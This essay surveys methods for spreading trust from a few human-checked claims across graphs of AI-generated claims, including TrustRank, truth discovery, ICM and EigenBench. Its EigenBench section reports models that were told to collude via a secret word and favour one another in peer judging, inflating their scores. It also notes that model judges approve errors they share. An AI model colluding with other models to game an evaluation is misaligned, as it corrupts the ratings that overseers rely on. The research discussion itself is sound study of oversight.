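Another program could draw the claim graph. *Plato's Cave* (Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that does this for research papers. A language model, GPT-5-mini, divides a paper into at most 16 short excerpts, labels each with a role such as hypothesis, evidence or conclusion, and identifies which excerpts depend on which. The system rejects a graph if it contains a cycle, an unknown role or a link to a missing node, and it rejected 22 of 832 graphs. These tests check only the graph's form, so a link from sound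 evidence to a conclusion that doesn't follow would pass.

Agents running a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, then search the web and rate each excerpt. A formula calculates each link's confidence from the ratings of the two excerpts it connects, the roles and the number of words the excerpts share. Low trust in one excerpt reduces trust in everything that depends on it.

Links that people draw need checking too. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced two claims through 3,693 documents: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and that it accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. About 80% of the citation paths for the crop figure, and 60% for the water figure, ended in a document that lacked the number or gave it without data or a source. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited in support contained original data.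 *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) describes similar problems in 242 papers on a claim about muscle disease.

Some of the irrigation authors also changed the claim by citing a source about water withdrawn as if it were about water consumed. The two differ because much of the water that farmers withdraw flows back into rivers and aquifers. "Irrigation withdraws 70% of freshwater" and "irrigation consumes 70% of freshwater" share four of their six distinct words, so a formula that rewards shared words would rate the link between them highly.

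### When many claims share one error

A model can accidentally produce something similar to the false nodes that attackers create on purpose. If it gets the dose of a drug wrong and repeats the mistake in a thousand answers, the graph gains a thousand nodes that all come from one error. Because the claims agree with one another, a program that looks for support between claims will probably link them. Merging restatements of a claim into one node removes the simplest version of this problem, much as TrustRank merges repeated links.

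Asking several models helps less than one might hope because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. This agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related.

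More recent evidence points the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

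Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking one another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In a claim graph, the same judge would approve links that rest on errors it shares. Plato's Cave uses two models from the same company to draw its links and rate its excerpts, which may make such approvals more likely.

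Sorting models by company would therefore miss some shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to measure shared errors directly. Each model answers a question five times, and every answer from one model is paired with every answer from the other, making 25 pairs. The method excludes pairs in which both answers are right, then calculates the share of the remaining pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose one model gives wrong answer X four times and the right answer once, and the other gives X three times and the right answer twice. Both give X in 12 pairs and both are right in two, so the rate is 12 out of 23, or 52%.

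A claim graph could treat models that often make the same errors as a single endorser. The drawback is that their agreement would also count only once when they are right.

There is some evidence that errors spread less widely within one model. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model tends to get certain groups of questions right or wrong together. Ali detected no such clustering when the answers were drawn independently. It appeared when all the questions in a run shared the random number that starts the sampling, or the same worked examples in the prompt. So one false claim may be only weak evidence about the model's claims on other questions. This doesn't conflict with the findings of Kim and colleagues, who compared answers to the same question. Ali's result is less reassuring about claims within one long answer, since they share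 a prompt and can build on earlier claims.

### What to check first, and how fast trust should fall

In TrustRank, human checkers started with pages from which trust could reach many others. Applied to AI claims, that rule is easy for a model to exploit by stating that some trivial truth supports everything. It seems safer to start from the conclusions people would act on and work back to the premises and links those conclusions depend on most.

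Plato's Cave calculates a fragility score using a minimum cut, the set of links with the least total confidence whose removal would leave no route from the paper's hypotheses to its conclusions. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues use the score to penalise fragile arguments, and they mention choosing the next node to verify as future work. A checker could use the links in the cut as a list of what to examine.

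Checkers also need a random sample of links, because important links may not be typical. Suppose 90% of the sampled loose links hold. If failures are independent, all the links hold 73% of the time in a chain of three and 59% of the time in a chain of five. A decay of about 0.9 per link would match that sample, before any splitting.

Trust should decay differently across different kinds of link. A builder could multiply trust by 1 at each machine-checked proof step, by 0.9 at each looser link, and by 0 where two claims are only consistent with each other. However, a factor of 1 causes trouble in cycles. If two mathematical statements imply each other, trust would pass between them without loss and grow in every round, so equivalent statements should share one node.

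### An example with two checked claims

Suppose a person has checked claims V1 and V2 and found both true, so each gets half of the restarts. V1 supports A and, wrongly, F1. V2 supports A and B. A and B are true but unchecked. F1 and F2 are false and support each other. With α at 0.85, V1 and V2 each score 0.15/2, or 0.075, because no other claim supports them. The other scores are

t(A) = 0.85 × (0.075/2 + 0.075/2) = 0.064

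t(B) = 0.85 × 0.075/2 = 0.032

t(F1) = 0.85 × (0.075/2 + t(F2))

t(F2) = 0.85 × t(F1)

Substituting the last equation into the one above it gives t(F1) = 0.032/(1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.115. F1 ranks above the two checked claims and above A, which both of them support. F2, at 0.098, also ranks above all three, although no checked claim supports it directly.

The cause is that F1 and F2 pass trust back and forth, as pages in a link farm do. V1 gives F1 only 0.032, the same as V2 gives B and half of what A receives, but the loop multiplies F1's score by 3.6, the factor 1/(1−α²) that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina derived for a link farm's target. A model creates such a loop whenever it gives two mistaken claims as reasons for each other.

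True claims can benefit in the same way. If A and B supported each other, A would score 0.33, the highest in the graph, without any new evidence from V1 or V2.

| Claim | α = 0.85 | α = 0.5 | Repeat visits ignored, α = 0.85 | Link from V1 to F1 removed, α = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2, each | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.075 |
| A, true | 0.064 | 0.125 | 0.425 | 0.096 |
| B, true | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.213 | 0.032 |
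| F1, false | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.213 | 0 |
| F2, false | 0.098 | 0.042 | 0.181 | 0 |

The third column of scores uses a different calculation, so only the order within it is comparable with the others.

### Stopping false claims from lifting each other

Lowering α to 0.5 puts A back above F1, because only 25% of the trust remains after each round trip between F1 and F2, down from 72%. Any α below about 0.71 would do this. But no value puts B above F1, since both receive the same amount from a checked claim and only F1 gets some of it back from F2. A low α also lowers the scores of sound conclusions that need many steps.

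Discounting cycles addresses the cause more directly. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) scores nodes by hitting time, which ignores repeat visits. With this scoring, F1 falls from well above B to a tie with it.

*Plato's Cave* forbids cycles, but this can discard real reasoning. Wachsmuth and colleagues allow them because arguments may reasonably refer to each other when they use different kinds of inference. A method described in *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (2013) keeps the cycles but counts each piece of evidence only once. It lists the paths by which evidence can reach a document and ignores any path that extends a shorter one by going round a loop. In the example, F1's only support would be the link from V1, however often F1 and F2 cite each other.

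F1 still ties with a true claim under these methods, because the link from V1 to F1 looks exactly like the link from V2 to B. Only checking the links can separate the two claims. If a person checks the four links from V1 and V2 and removes the bad one, F1 and F2 drop to zero and A rises to 0.096. Before its removal, that link put 46% of all the trust in the graph on false claims, even though the person had judged both V1 and V2 correctly. *Micropublications*, which describes a way to record biomedical claims with their evidence, similarly treats a claim as questionable if the citation behind it distorts its source.

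A claim graph can easily contain more links than claims, so nobody can check every link. Checking should usually start with the links near the seeds because they carry the most trust.

The remaining option is to count only independent paths. Reiter and Stubblebine (1997), in *Path Independence for Authentication in Large-Scale Systems*, studied this for cryptographic keys, where a user relies on a chain of others to vouch for a key they don't know. Chains with no intermediary in common give more assurance than chains that all pass through the same one. Their follow-up, *Resilient authentication using path independence* (1998), gives evidence that no efficient method can always find the largest set of independent paths, and proposes approximations.

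A has two independent paths from the seeds, while B and F1 have one each. A rule requiring two independent paths would accept A and reject F1, but it would also reject B, just as strict rules against false accounts shut out honest newcomers.

Paths that look separate in the graph may still share a mistake. If one model drew both links to A, a single misreading of A could make both links wrong. It makes sense to treat whoever drew a link as another intermediary on the path. By that standard, a graph whose links all come from one model has no independent paths, however many checked claims it starts from.

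### Why not test the claims directly?

One objection is that a web page's reputation depends partly on what other people think of it, whereas a claim's truth does not. Wachsmuth and colleagues acknowledge that popularity often doesn't match merit and that PageRank ignores an argument's content. One can check some of a model's claims directly, for example by running a program to see whether it sorts a list correctly, or opening a report to see whether it contains a certain figure.

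The objection is right for claims like these, and direct tests are becoming cheap. Plato's Cave spent about $0.15 and a median of 65 minutes on each of 104 research papers. Its results don't show that the graph is worth having, though. A paper that the collection's compilers had labelled good outscored one they had labelled bad about 76% of the time, but the team had tuned the settings on the same papers. The team also didn't compare the system with a simpler method, so the web searches may account for most of that result.

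Other claims cost too much to test or can't be tested in time. Nobody can observe today whether a new drug will be safe over twenty years, but people can check the laboratory results behind the claim and whether the claim follows from them. Spreading trust from these checks can help identify which claims deserve an expensive test and which conclusions depend on a link that nobody has examined. The drug would still need a twenty-year trial, and a high trust score would not justify ending it early.

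## Experiments that spread a few checked labels over AI outputs

Researchers spread known facts over networks of claims long before language models wrote many of those claims. In 2011 Yin and Tan published semi-supervised truth discovery, a method for working out which of several conflicting values on the web is correct. It is semi-supervised because it starts with the right answers for only a few items.

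### A few known facts among conflicting websites

Earlier methods didn't use any facts already known to be true. They estimated each website's reliability from the values it gave, and each value's reliability from the websites that gave it, assuming that a value on more websites is more likely to be right. Yin and Tan objected that websites copy false values from one another, and that out-of-date values often outnumber current ones.

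In their network each node is a claim, and each pair of related claims i and j has a weight w(i,j). The weight is positive if one website makes both claims or if the claims give similar values, and negative if they conflict. Known facts keep a confidence score c of 1. The program chooses all the other scores to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ |w(i,j)| · (c(i) − s(i,j) · c(j))²

where s(i,j) is 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. The sum is small when claims from the same website have similar scores and conflicting claims have opposite scores.

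Suppose a person has checked that a website names a book's author correctly. The same site dates the book to 1998, while three other sites give 2001. A majority vote would choose 2001. Under Yin and Tan's objective, the 1998 claim scores 1 because it shares a website with the known fact, and the 2001 claim scores −1. The agreement of the other three sites doesn't matter, because nothing connects them to a known fact.

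Each unchecked claim's final score is a weighted average of its neighbours' scores, with the sign reversed for conflicts. An average can't exceed 1, so a false claim can't overtake the checked claims as F1 overtook V1 and V2 in the earlier example, where TrustRank added up trust. But averaging alone doesn't make confidence fall with distance, so without contrary evidence the last claim in a chain of twenty would also score 1. An extra term that pulls every score towards zero fixes this. With all the weights in the book example at 1 and a pull of 0.2, the 1998 claim would score 0.73 and the 2001 claim −0.61.

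The method also has trouble when false values conflict with each other. If 1998 is known to be right, and two other sites give 2001 and 2003, each wrong date scores only −0.33. Because the two wrong dates conflict, the method pushes them toward opposite scores, even though both are false. Spreading distrust repeatedly on Epinions caused a similar problem, because it treated people distrusted by a distrusted user as trusted.

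Yin and Tan report that their method was more accurate than existing ones, and that even a very small number of known facts greatly helps to identify trustworthy sources. *MedTruth* (2018) applies the idea to medical data, using trusted sources instead of trusted facts. One simulation with 100 questions randomly changed 5% of the trusted sources' answers and 95% of the other sources' answers. When the trusted sources were reliable, the method needed fewer of them if it gave them more weight. The simulated sources were easy to tell apart, since the trusted ones were nearly always right and the others were nearly always wrong.

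Truth discovery may also be a poor fit for AI claims. *ICE* (2016), a study of credibility on social media, describes the method as suitable for narrow topics such as prices and flight arrivals but hard to apply to complex online discussion. A flight has one correct arrival time to pick out from those that sources report, but there is no similar set of competing values for a model's explanation of why a treaty failed.

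### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without known facts altogether. In their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), a language model labels a set of statements true or false and searches for labels that fit together. It tries to maximise

U = w·P − I

P measures how well the labels predict one another. For each statement, the model sees all the other statements with their labels and gives a probability to this statement's label. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that both have the label "true". The weight w sets the balance between the two. (Wen and colleagues call it α.)

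Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few statements, usually eight.
2. Pick a statement and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the other labels.
3. Change labels where this helps to remove contradictions.
4. Keep the changes if U rises. If U falls, keep them only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
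5. Return to step 2. The search can pick a statement that already has a label, so it can correct earlier mistakes.

The team then trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and tested them on new examples. The table compares their accuracy with that of models trained on other labels.

| Task | ICM's labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
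| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The reference labels are the correct answers, except in the third row, where each is a single human annotator's verdict. ICM therefore did better than ordinary human labels on that task and about as well as correct labels on the other three. Five people who tried the last task averaged only 60%.

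The team also used ICM's labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another Anthropic model assigned the scores, so the comparison lacks an independent human check.

### What would checked labels add?

ICM has no human-checked seeds, but Wen and colleagues varied its starting labels on the misconceptions task. Starting from correct labels gave about the same average accuracy as starting from random ones, with slightly less variation between runs. Starting with every label wrong lowered accuracy only moderately.

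This is reassuring if the starting labels are bad, but it also suggests that a few correct ones would have little lasting influence. ICM can overwrite its starting labels, whereas a TrustRank seed receives its share of restarts in every round. For human-checked labels to have a lasting effect, a designer would have to stop the search from changing them.

Fixed labels would be most useful for tasks where ICM fails. Wen and colleagues imagined a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better without telling it about this preference. ICM did no better than guessing. Labels based on the model's usual idea of a good poem would be just as consistent with each other as labels based on the sun. A few labelled pairs could reveal the person's preference, but the team didn't test this.

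Models also learned more from ICM's labels than from labels the team made with the same overall accuracy but randomly placed errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, many of the remaining errors are probably the model's own misconceptions, and searching for more coherence would not remove them.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of when such methods work. It argues that ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labelling all optimize the same objective, exactly or approximately, and that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produced the real data well. These methods therefore start from everything the model learned in pretraining, most of which nobody has checked.

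In self-training, a model learns from a small set of checked labels, labels a larger set itself, and then trains on both. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) extends this from final answers to the reasoning behind them. It warns that wrong self-made labels can mislead the model and that the errors can build up. If the process repeats, each round takes the model another step away from the labels people supplied. Many methods keep only the labels the model is confident about, but this doesn't remove confident mistakes.

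### Coherent labels that miss the truth

A set of labels can be perfectly consistent and still track something other than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to provoke this error. They tested several methods that use no labels, including a relative of ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. They also tested methods that learn from labelled easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. These labels are the closest the study comes to checked seeds, although they came from an existing dataset and not from people checking AI outputs.

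In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think the character's opinion did more harm because it stands out more to the model.

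The clearest case of a coherent but false labelling comes from public statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Each statement also had a label for political leaning, unrelated to whether it was true. Even when the prompt asked for factual accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The only exceptions combined many predictors of one particular type. Training the model on the true and false number comparisons did not prevent this error on political statements.

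Easy labels did help in a test with safe and malicious computer commands. The training sets contained 99% or 100% safe examples, because nearly all the available examples may be safe in practice. Methods trained on these sets ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one at most 75% of the time. The method trained only on number comparisons did so 87% of the time with the larger of two Llama models, because the shortage of malicious examples didn't affect it, but only 67% of the time with the smaller model.

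The methods were also overconfident about questions with no factual answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value statements, every method gave both similar confidence. A system that spreads trust from checked claims would need a way to leave such statements unscored.

Combining easy labels with unlabelled data sometimes worked better than either alone, but not reliably. The study used Llama 3.1 models, which are now far behind the best, and it left out methods that retrain the whole model. Some of its mixtures were artificial. Its warning about silent failure still applies to stronger models. Someone who uses these methods because no correct labels exist can't tell from the results that the labels track political leaning.

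### Models that judge one another

EigenTrust needs ratings between peers, and language models can supply them. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) had models judge one another's answers against a "constitution", a written list of values such as kindness or conservatism. Two models answer the same question, often one from the Reddit forum AskReddit, without being shown the constitution. A third model, which isn't told which models wrote the answers, comments on each answer in light of the constitution, then picks the better one or declares a tie.

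The team estimates from these choices how often judge i would pick model j's answer as the best, and calls this T(i,j). Each model's score is then

t(j) = Σ t(i) · T(i,j)

where the sum runs over every judge i. This is the trust equation with α at 1, so the calculation never restarts. It begins with equal scores for all the models. Since every judge gives every model at least a little trust, any other starting scores would lead to the same result. EigenBench thus has no pre-trusted judge, and its scores record what the group agrees on.

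Judges with higher scores get more weight, on the assumption that a model that follows the constitution well also judges other models well. Chang and colleagues expect this to hold for kindness but perhaps not for plain speaking. EigenTrust similarly assumes that peers who serve good files are also good judges of other peers.

To compare the model judges with people, the team asked seven people, including some of the paper's authors, to judge answers from eight models for kindness. Each person made about 400 judgments. The team turned each person's and each model judge's choices into a list of scores for the eight models, then measured how far apart the lists were on a scale from 0 to 2. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model judge.

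The figure for people is too low because it includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros it is 0.366, so the models were somewhat closer to people than people were to one another. But 400 judgments give only rough scores, and this noise probably adds more to the distance between two people than to the distance between a person and a model with more judgments. The comparison also covers individual model judges, not EigenBench's combined scores.

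A second check used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. From these judgments, EigenBench ranked 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order by accuracy, far more than chance would explain. It was good at identifying the weak models but less good at ranking the strong ones, as 11 of its 12 mistakes were among the 36 pairs formed by the nine most accurate models. Grok 3 Mini had the highest accuracy, 84.0%, but came third, behind Qwen models with 72.9% in first place and 77.5% in second. Models from one company may favour each other's answers because they make the same mistakes, although the team didn't test this explanation.

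Without a trusted judge, colluding models can also vote for each other. Chang and colleagues started with three versions of GPT-4.1 Mini and added up to five more that were told to use a secret word and prefer answers containing it. The colluders' scores rose rapidly as their number grew, even though they didn't always follow the instructions. The team expects that colluders that followed the instructions more reliably would dominate the ranking once they were in the majority.

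The paper also describes a version with human restarts, in which the calculation jumps with a chosen probability to a person's own ratings of the models. These ratings replace the restart list d. The team computed scores for six models using two people's ratings and various restart probabilities. The scores without restarts generally fell between those of the two people. The experiment shows how to add human judgment, but it didn't test whether doing so protects against colluders.

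### How AI agents come to trust a teammate

EigenBench's judges compare answers without knowing who wrote them. Agents that work together can instead build a history with each teammate. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured how that history affects the amount of checking they do. Like EigenBench, the study uses no human-checked seeds.

Four agents try to escape from a room by giving a four-part password, and each knows one part. In each round an agent can pass, pay a coin to check a puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Three of the agents run the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script, so Chen controls when it fails. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

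| Model | No memory of earlier games | D always right | D wrong in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four more capable models checked about 60–85% less when teammate D was always right. One early failure eliminated this reduction for Gemini 3.1 Pro and part of it for Opus and GPT-5.1. Chen describes a similar effect for Sonnet, but Sonnet's average number of checks was the same with and without the failure. The counts include checks on the whole team, so they only partly measure trust in D.

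The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D after two failures in a row, compared with 24% when the same two failures were far apart. EigenTrust would treat the two cases alike, because its local trust score subtracts the number of bad experiences from the number of good ones. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on D, while the two Claude models checked the whole team. If a reputation system like TrustFlow counted each check against the agent being checked, D's failure would also lower the scores of teammates who had done nothing wrong.

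Models that learned to trust generally did better in the game, and indecision caused 99% of the deaths of the model that never learned. This result depends on the game's rules, which punish a team for waiting. A game in which a wrong answer killed the whole team would presumably reward more checking. The samples were small, with five runs for each model when D was always right and ten for each pattern of failures.

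### How many witnesses are two agreeing models?

Kim and colleagues reported that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. This figure allows a rough calculation of how strongly a second model's agreement suggests that an answer is correct.

If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. When both are wrong, they choose the same answer a third of the time, so they agree on a wrong answer on about 1.3% of questions. An answer they agree on is therefore right with odds of 48 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for a single model's answer.

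Now suppose the two models find the same questions hard, so that both are wrong on 10%, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They agree on the right answer on 70% of questions and on a wrong one on 6%, so the odds that a shared answer is right are about 12 to 1. The second model's agreement multiplies the odds by about 3, compared with 12 for an independent model. Even if each further model also multiplied the odds by 3, it would take more than two to match the evidence from one independent model.

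The 10% is an assumption, and the real figure will vary with the models and the subject. Measuring it requires questions with known answers, because two models that always agree may both be right or may share the same errors. EigenBench's GPQA data could be used to measure it, but Chang and colleagues report only how the models ranked.

Combining many predictors from a single model has similar limits. Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256, hoping that at least some would track the truth. This helped with some distracting features but did not reliably solve the problem.

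### Accuracy by distance from the checked labels

None of these experiments measures how accuracy changes with distance from claims that people have checked. The closest evidence comes from methods that Canavan and colleagues trained on number comparisons, but that evidence covers only one large jump between subjects, with no links to count as a measure of distance.

Existing data would be enough for a first test. The training set on common misconceptions that Wen and colleagues used has 2,560 answers with known labels. A researcher could reveal 20 of the labels, hold them fixed, and have a model link answers that support or contradict each other. The researcher could then spread trust from those 20 answers and compare the scores with the hidden labels, separately for answers one link away, two links away, and so on.

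The test would need to compare the propagated labels at each distance from a seed with labels the model produces without any seeds. ICM reaches about 91% accuracy on this task with no human labels, so a method that was 90% accurate three links from a seed would have gained nothing from the checked labels at that distance.
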